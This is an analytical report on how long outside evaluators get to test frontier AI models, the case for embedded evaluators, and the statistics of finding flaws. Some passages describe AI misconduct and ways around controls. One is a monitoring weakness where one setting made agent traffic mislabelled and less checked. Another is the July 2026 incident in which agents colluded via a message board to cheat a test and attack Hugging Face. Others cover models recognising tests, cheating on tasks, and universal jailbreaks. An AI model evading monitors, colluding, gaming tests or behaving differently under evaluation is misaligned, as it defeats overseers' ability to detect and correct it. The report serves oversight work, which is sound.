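How much these drawbacks matter depends on whether the new model is safer. The company has to find that out during the testing window, and the results can be mixed. Anthropic found that in longer conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. A company can also give vetted defenders early access while it continues testing for general release. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it already had an access programme for life scientists and was preparing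 to open one for security workers. Early access would help defenders during a delay, but ordinary customers would still have to wait.

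## The case for continuous assessment instead of longer testing before release

The dispute over deadlines is mostly about the weeks before a launch. Researchers at METR, Apollo Research and GovAI think those weeks get too much attention. A model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, so they want outsiders to follow its development from training onwards. On this view, giving evaluators an extra two weeks before release would be too late, because the model could already have done harm during internal use.

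The idea of continuous assessment is older than the current arrangements. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, suggested testing a model when it beats the best earlier one during training, after a big update, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warned that a one-time assessment can quickly go out of date because companies keep changing the products they build around their models.

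### Why the weeks before release may be too late

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three limits of testing only the final checkpoint. The most basic is that companies use their best models internally before releasing them. During that time, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. The usual filters may not be in place to stop it. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally.

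If a company's staff start using a model ten weeks before its launch and outside evaluators get it only for the last two, staff use it for eight weeks before anyone outside the company examines it. Postponing the launch by two weeks would give the evaluators four weeks, but only giving them access earlier would shorten the eight weeks before their testing begins.

The danger also depends on what the company lets its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) access, which of their actions it monitors, and who responds to an alarm. An evaluator who connects to a checkpoint from outside sees little of this. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. Changing a single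 setting made the system mislabel agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Three weeks is not much longer than an ordinary testing window, so the employee's access probably mattered more here than the time.

The remaining problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards. Longer testing would help little, since a model that recognises a test on the first day will probably still recognise it in the fourth week. Evaluators inside a company can read records of the model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test, or study the model's internal workings. But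 *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, does not treat time and access as alternatives, and recommends better access for outside evaluators because they currently lack both.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Apollo's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed-off environment, used a message board to work together and cheat on their test, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released and has since shut down.

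Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This is hard to dispute, since a pre-release test of the main model involved would have come after the attack, and OpenAI shut that model down and never released it.

It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have caught the danger, since OpenAI's own staff had the access and still missed it. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. Another team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage on the board led to a security alert on 5 July. The attack followed on 11 July, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening. An outsider whose job was to follow up such signs might have connected them, but so might an employee with enough time. Apollo also had an interest in making the argument, since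 it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

Earlier internal tests, such as those OpenAI requires before its staff use a model widely, would not fully solve the problem either. The agents in July attacked during a test, so companies also need to monitor the environments in which they run tests.

The investigation that followed was also short of time. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had six days at OpenAI to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. They could not read everything, so they gave much of the work to Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and did not let them query the unreleased model. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" during their last visit, when they received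 a much fuller set of data. Evaluators working inside a company can therefore face the same problems as testers with a short pre-release window, including late data.

### How embedded assessment works

In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its evaluators must settle.

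| Question | Options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All of them, with the access of an employee doing similar work |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
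| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on them in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
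| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee, then the board; in time, a government body if that fails |

Some advocates of continuous assessment accept periodic reviews only as a stopgap. They argue that developers keep retraining models, giving them new tools and changing their permissions, so the findings of an evaluator who leaves after a month are soon outdated. Evaluators who stay can also check whether a fix works. They have already signed the agreements, obtained the permissions and learned the systems, which would save some of the days testers now spend on set-up before a launch.

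METR tried part of this approach in early 2026, without sending staff to every company. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, whether or not it was about to release them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators in a September essay in which he also called on the industry to slow down. In October, Anthropic announced an arrangement that put six METR employees in its offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require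 them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic says it made the arrangement because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, as some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outside evaluators can see that material and report their conclusions.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run.

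The publication rules at OpenAI are more complicated than at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The restriction on employee conversations weakens one of the main advantages of working on site, which is hearing from staff things that no document records.

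Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. That seems right for now. Four months with access to selected models and records is much more than testers get before a launch, but it isn't continuous, and it is less than a senior safety researcher at the company would have.

### What deeper access has revealed

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026, with different levels of access. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen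 only the evidence in the report.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared in the internal version but not the public one also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

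METR had much more information for its November work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes training metrics, figures on computing, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold intended as an early warning that AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed that threshold.

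In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

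So access changed an important finding, though not METR's view that the immediate risk was low. It is harder to say how much of the change came from working closely with the company. The October and November reviews can't be compared directly because they covered different risks. METR took the 1.97 from the private report, which the October reviewers also had, and an evaluator could have calculated it without working inside Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR also wrote that her colleagues had worked on the November investigation for months. They had more time as well as more data, and the result doesn't show which mattered more.

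Outsiders have trouble checking the findings, too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. By comparison, when METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its September release, it had ten working days of remote access, and it noted that Anthropic could review and edit its summary.

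### Independence, staff and the launch date

Evaluators who work inside a company for a long time learn more about it, but they may also become less willing to criticise it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it can still speak freely, although readers can't know what a more distant evaluator would have written.

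More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that tries to deal with this. It asks companies to embed several organisations, so that the result doesn't depend on one organisation's judgement. It says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and be able to speak directly to its board. They should also be protected from lawsuits and from losing their funding over an unwelcome result.

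Another difficulty is that continuous assessment could worsen the shortage of qualified testers before launches. If Apollo's six evaluators each work a 40-hour week for four months, they will spend about 4,100 tester-hours at OpenAI, nearly 13 times the 320 in the earlier example of a two-week campaign. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to take staff away from pre-release testing, at least until the field grows. Automation might help, but the investigators at OpenAI found that the AI agents assisting them were often unreliable.

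Access is also voluntary. Gyges points out that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Charnock and colleagues add that a company which lets evaluators in runs legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids. For example, a court could order it to hand over what they found. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would also let it leave when the findings were bad.

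Even with permanent evaluators, a company would still have to decide when a model is ready for release. Someone would have to test what the final version can do, including how much it could help with biological weapons, and managers would need time to consider the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter describes embedding as a complement to other oversight. Quarterly reports may also come too late for a particular launch. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, for instance, could both have reached customers between one report and the next.

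## How much time testers have been given

Published testing windows since 2022 range from three days to several months. GPT-4 had the longest windows, and OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for it in August 2022. Most windows published since late 2024 last between three days and three weeks, and they have not become steadily longer or shorter.

Much of this record comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack list that ends in April 2026. The author compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and asks readers to check the original documents. Rows marked "quoted by miclchen" are second-hand. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR also had a "limited time window" with an early version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. A dash in the table means the source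 does not specify the version.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Up to six months by press accounts; about seven from first recruiting to launch | — | Financial Times; OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint | Google, quoted by miclchen |
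| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | About ten weeks before launch | Several checkpoints | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | — | Washington Post |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | Six days | — | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About one week | — | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Seven days | Earlier checkpoint | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
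| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | — | Both quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | External evaluators | One week | — | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint on 10 July | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo Research | A week or less | Early checkpoint (UK institute) | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen |
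| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK institute | Eight days | — | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI (US) | One week | — | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK institute | Three working days | — | miclchen |
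| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI (US) | One week | — | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | METR | "Limited", in March | Early version | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Eight days | Two checkpoints | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
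| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | No length in METR's report | Final checkpoint, and one without refusals | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR | Ten working days | — | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | Near-final | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK institute | "Limited" | — | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | METR | Ten working days | — | METR |

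### What the lengths measure

METR said it had three weeks with o3, while OpenAI said METR had 15 days. The two figures agree if OpenAI meant working days, but if it meant calendar days, its figure is six days shorter.

Testers can also have less time to work than the dates of access and launch suggest. The UK institute received an early checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday, leaving five working days at most. Apollo got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and a newer one two days later. The model launched ten days after the newer checkpoint arrived, but according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it spent less time than that on testing.

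The number of days is also a poor guide to how much testing took place. In its three days with GPT-6 Astra, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times and a control version 20,000 times. OpenAI gave Apollo a high usage limit for two of those days. METR had more than three times as long with Mythos 5.1 but used only three sets of tasks, because it relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

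### Whether testing time has shrunk

The Financial Times report compares the longest testing time reported for GPT-4, six months, with the shortest for o3, less than a week. METR had about three weeks with o3. The GPT-4 figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI gave the month it began recruiting experts but not how long each expert had the model, and some may have joined late.

Open-ended probing by outside experts seems to have become much shorter. It may have lasted up to seven months for GPT-4, and it lasted about ten weeks before the launch of GPT-4o. For GPT-5, a Microsoft team of more than 70 experts spent "several weeks" on it. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so miclchen does not count that team as independent.

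METR's testing windows grew at first, from about a week each for o1-preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 to about three weeks each for o3 and GPT-5. Its later windows of known length, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were two weeks each, which is shorter than in mid-2025 but longer than in 2024. METR received GPT-5 20 working days before launch, the length that the European code of practice considers appropriate for most tests, but tested it for only about three weeks.

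METR's remark that it had less time with o3 than with o1 seems to contradict these figures, but it was probably referring to the full o1 model rather than o1-preview. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which also lists its model reports, has separate entries for o1 and o1-preview, and the o1 entry is from January 2025.

The UK institute had at most five working days with Sonnet 4.5, six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Three models in five months are too few to establish a trend, but each testing period was much shorter than the three weeks METR had with GPT-5 shortly before. Apollo had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5 and three days with Astra. The testers who told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks may be right about their own work, though METR's record since 2024 doesn't match this.

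The published lengths may also be unrepresentative. miclchen included only models with a stated or approximate length and warns that many others had outside tests of unknown length. METR tends to mention the time as a caveat. For example, it wrote that it did its o3 work "over only three weeks". If testers mostly report their time when they consider it too short, typical windows are longer than the published ones. But companies that allow a long window also have a reason to publicise it, so the published windows could be either shorter or longer than is typical.

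### One model with a long window and a short one

Testers of GPT-4o had months or just a week, depending on the kind of test. Outside experts worked with a series of checkpoints from early March 2024 until late June, about six weeks after the launch. OpenAI's preparedness team did its tests for catastrophic risks in one week, and whether that was enough is still in dispute.

The experts gave broad feedback on versions of the model at different stages of training, some with unfinished safeguards, while the preparedness team had a set protocol to run on a model close to release. Ten weeks of general probing would do little to make up for a hurried test of biological weapons risk, unless some of the experts were also testing for that risk.

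METR published its report on GPT-4o on 7 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. Its reports on o1-preview, GPT-5 and Opus 5.5 came out on launch day. Readers now get METR's findings sooner, but METR has to finish by a date the company chooses.

### From the last test to the launch

For four models, public dates show how long managers had to consider an outside tester's results. The last column gives the number of full working days between the tester's last day, or its preliminary results, and launch day.

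| Model | Tester | End of testing or preliminary results | Launch | Full working days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | Monday 9 September 2024 | Thursday 12 September | Two |
| GPT-5 | METR | Friday 1 August 2025 | Thursday 7 August | Three |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Friday 14 November 2025 | Wednesday 19 November | Two |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | Thursday 20 November 2025 | Monday 24 November | One |

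Managers may have heard about serious findings during testing. But if the UK institute had found something alarming on its last day with Opus 4.5, Anthropic would have had a Friday and a weekend to deal with it before the planned launch.

A longer gap between testing and release gives managers more time to act on the results, but it also gives the company more time to change the model. METR finished testing Mythos Preview at least a week before its release and saw only an early version. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch and that its outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix worked. The UK institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

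A launch can take several days. OpenAI gave the model announced in *GPT-6 Astra* to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying users over the following days. A problem found in that period would have reached fewer people than one found after the full release.

### How often new models come out

Anthropic's recent releases show how the testing windows compare with the time between models.

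| Model | Release | Days since the last model in the same line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | — | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | miclchen |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | — | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | Anthropic's system card |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 | Anthropic |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | — | Anthropic |
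| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 | Anthropic |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 | Anthropic's announcement |

From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, Anthropic released at least eight models, one every 24 days on average. A window of ten working days (two calendar weeks) is more than half of that interval. It is roughly a quarter of the time between successive Opus models, which averaged about 60 days.

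The 24-day figure matters more to an evaluator that tests every release. If both of METR's September windows closed the day before launch, METR would have been testing Anthropic's models on 20 of the 25 weekdays from 18 August to 21 September. Evaluators that work with several companies can also face launches close together. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, and two smaller GPT-6 models on the same day as Opus 5.5.

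Testing can last longer than these intervals between launches, because companies develop several models at once and can test one while launching another. The time available to test a finished model can also be much shorter than the interval. For example, two months may pass between launches, with the final checkpoint ready only for the last two weeks.

### What the published record leaves out

miclchen's list has one Google model and none from xAI, Meta or Chinese developers. It also ends before GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Mythos 5.2. A model's absence from the list is no evidence that its testers had little time, since the list leaves out any model without a known length.

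METR reports that it tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. It does such independent tests after release, so it had no time with these models before launch, though other testers may have. METR's page lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access, but it lists no report on an xAI model.

Some detailed reports omit how long testers had. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gives three estimates of the model's time horizon, meaning how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11 hours if METR counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Without knowing how long METR had, readers can't judge whether too little time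 contributed to the uncertainty.

The least is known about how much time companies' own staff have had for testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, so METR's ten days cover only a small part of the testing. Anthropic's staff may have had months with earlier checkpoints and only days with the final one.

OpenAI's system card for Astra gives some clues about its internal timetable. The company built two of its alignment tests after the model had finished training, so staff had time to design and run new tests before launch. It built another after the July attack on Hugging Face, when less than eight weeks remained before launch. In a separate test, Astra took 29 hours to break into one version of a web browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. The test ran for 41 hours in total, more than half of a three-day window.

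OpenAI also estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra's safeguards used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard chip. A thousand such chips would do that work in just over eight days, and ten thousand would do it in 20 hours. OpenAI used a lot of computing for the tests, but the estimate doesn't cover how long its staff had to read the results or how many of the tests they repeated on the final checkpoint.

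## Whether more testing time finds more problems

A longer testing window is worthwhile if it lets testers find problems they would otherwise miss. There seems to be no published experiment in which similar teams had different amounts of time to test the same model, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that extra time helps testers a lot in finding some flaws but doesn't help them find others.

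### The chance of finding a flaw

Suppose a model has one flaw, and a tester who looks for it finds it at an average rate *r*, such as once per 100 hours. There are *n* testers. Each has the model for *T* working hours and loses *s* of them to set-up, so together they search for *n*(*T* − *s*) tester-hours. In any short stretch of searching, the chance of missing the flaw is slightly less than one. Multiplying these chances together over the whole search gives exp(−*r*·*n*·(*T* − *s*)). The probability that the testers find the flaw is therefore

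P = 1 − exp(−*r*·*n*·(*T* − *s*))

or zero if the window ends before set-up does.

In an invented example, four testers work eight-hour days, need two days for set-up, and find a particular flaw at a rate of 1/100 per tester-hour. A three-day window leaves one day of searching, or 32 tester-hours, so the chance of finding the flaw is 1 − exp(−0.32), or about 27%. A 20-day window leaves 18 days of searching, or 576 tester-hours, and the chance rises to about 99.7%. These results depend heavily on the assumed rate.

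| Window in working days | Tester-hours after set-up | Flaw found once per 10 hours | Once per 100 hours | Once per 1,000 hours | Test cannot reveal the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 96% | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| 5 | 96 | Over 99.9% | 62% | 9% | 0% |
| 10 | 256 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 23% | 0% |
| 20 | 576 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% | 44% | 0% |

Testers find the easy flaw in three days, so a longer window adds almost nothing. For the flaw that takes 100 hours to find, most of the benefit comes in the first two weeks. A team could easily miss the hardest one even with a whole month.

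When *r* is zero, extra time running the same test does not help. A virology exam, for example, will never show that a model flatters its users, however often testers run it. Extra time would help only if someone used it to build a different test.

By the same formula, if the four testers cut their set-up from two days to one, their chance of finding the 100-hour flaw in a three-day window rises from 27% to 47%. A fourth day would have the same effect, as would better tools that doubled the rate at which they find flaws.

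This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that testers don't duplicate each other's work, that the checkpoint they test contains the flaw, and that they recognise it when they see it. Testers try their best ideas first, so the rate probably falls as those run out, which makes the later days of a long window less valuable than the formula predicts. But testers also learn how a model behaves, and some flaws may become easier to find in the second week. Nobody knows *r* in advance. If a team finds nothing in 576 hours, the model may be safe, the flaw may be very hard to find, or the team may have used the wrong test.

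### What a clean result rules out

Many tests consist of automated runs, so the number of runs matters more than the hours. If a model fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of *N* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with no failures at 95% confidence, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*). For large *N*, this is close to 3/*N* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

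A hundred test runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million such runs.

Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.6 on about 2,400 automated investigations, running each of about 770 starting instructions three times. If no investigation had shown a particular failure, the upper bound on that failure's rate would be one in 800 if all the runs were independent. Runs from the same instruction are not independent, and counting each instruction once raises the bound to about one in 260. A model that has a million conversations a day could fail in nearly 4,000 of them and still be within that bound. Anthropic acknowledged that a test so much smaller than real use was "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

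The bound also applies only to situations like the ones in the test. OpenAI tries to get closer to real use by taking old conversations and having the new model rewrite the last reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this method to estimate that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. At that rate, a tester would need to sample about 35,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one violation.

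Computers can produce runs on this scale quickly, but checking them takes longer. At five minutes each, reading 2,400 transcripts would take 200 hours, or more than six working days for a team of four. Deeper access to the model can reduce the number of runs needed. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators get less variable results if they can see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word. A tester can then read off a probability of one in 10,000 instead of repeating the test until the event happens.

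The same arithmetic applies to hours of searching. If testers find nothing in *H* hours, the upper bound on the rate is 3/*H* successes per hour. 10a Labs spent 16 hours on Opus 5's safeguards without completing a task, which is still consistent with a rate of nearly one success every five hours.

### How long it takes to break safeguards

Safeguard testing gives the best public figures for how quickly experts find a flaw. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different forbidden requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours to develop a new jailbreak for the other. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had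 tested.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, a speaker from the institute says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

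If seven hours is a typical search time, the formula gives four experts a 99% chance of success in a single day after set-up. This is a rough estimate from one case, but it suggests that a skilled team can often show managers within a few days that safeguards are breakable.

Finding and fixing the remaining weaknesses takes much longer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI then added defences that reduced this to zero. Four private testing organisations also tested for over a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

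UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its own tests, often within hours. The extra rounds therefore uncovered more problems and gave OpenAI a chance to fix them. OpenAI worked on blocking each jailbreak, but the institute expected to find similar ones if it kept testing. Real attackers would probably need longer, because the institute could see the exact wording of the rules and the reasoning of the system that enforced them, which attackers cannot.

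In an earlier test, by contrast, no one found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack filters designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave them ten forbidden questions as targets. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and checked against a survey of the participants.

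Testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, so the upper bound on the rate of finding one is about one per 1,570 hours. At that rate, the four testers in the example would have about a 2% chance of finding one in a three-day window and about a 31% chance in a 20-day window. A company that tested such filters only briefly would learn very little from finding no jailbreak.

These totals can't be compared directly, because the systems and the testers' access differed, and a specialist who attacks safeguards for a living may find as much in an hour as a volunteer does in many. But they do show that the same kind of flaw may take ten minutes to find or stay hidden for thousands of hours, depending on the safeguards, the request and the tester.

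### Scores that rise with effort

More elicitation can also raise the estimate of what a model can do. In 2025, UK AISI ran two weeks of concentrated experiments to improve the harness for a leading model, changing its instructions, its tools and the way it organised long tasks. The model's success rate on the institute's cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. It is unclear whether the institute measured this partly on tasks it had used for tuning, which would exaggerate the gain.

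Two weeks is as long as METR's entire window with Opus 5.5, so an evaluator with that much time could not do this work and also run the main tests. Evaluators can do some of it in advance on an older model, but a new model may respond best to different instructions or tools, and they can only find that out once they have it. The better harness also used less computing, reaching a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the unimproved one needed.

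Larger computing budgets have a similar effect. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. Fixed budgets cut off the longest tasks first, so a tester with a low usage cap may record failures on the tasks that matter most. The Decoder reported that about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

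UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the computing budget, and the researchers saw no plateau. A larger budget would probably have raised the scores again, so there is no obvious point at which to stop testing.

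This is good evidence that effort matters. But much of that effort is computing, so a higher usage cap may help testers more than an extra week under a low cap. A single long attempt still takes time, because the model must finish each step before starting the next.

### When testers run out of suitable tests

Some evaluators have said that they could not reach a firm conclusion. The clearest case is Apollo Research's work on Opus 4.6. Apollo found no serious misalignment in its early tests, but the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's summary, published with Apollo's agreement, says the work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

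Another month with the existing tests would probably not have helped Apollo. It needed time to build better experiments, and those might not have worked either.

The UK institute tested the same model for three working days and reported no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, but when shown pairs of conversations, one from a test and one from real use, it picked out the test 80% of the time. The institute warned that the model might behave differently in real use, or sabotage research so rarely that a limited set of scenarios would miss it. The institute still drew a conclusion and stated these doubts alongside it, while Apollo thought the doubts too serious to draw one. Readers who see only that the institute finished and Apollo did not could easily overestimate how much more the institute knew.

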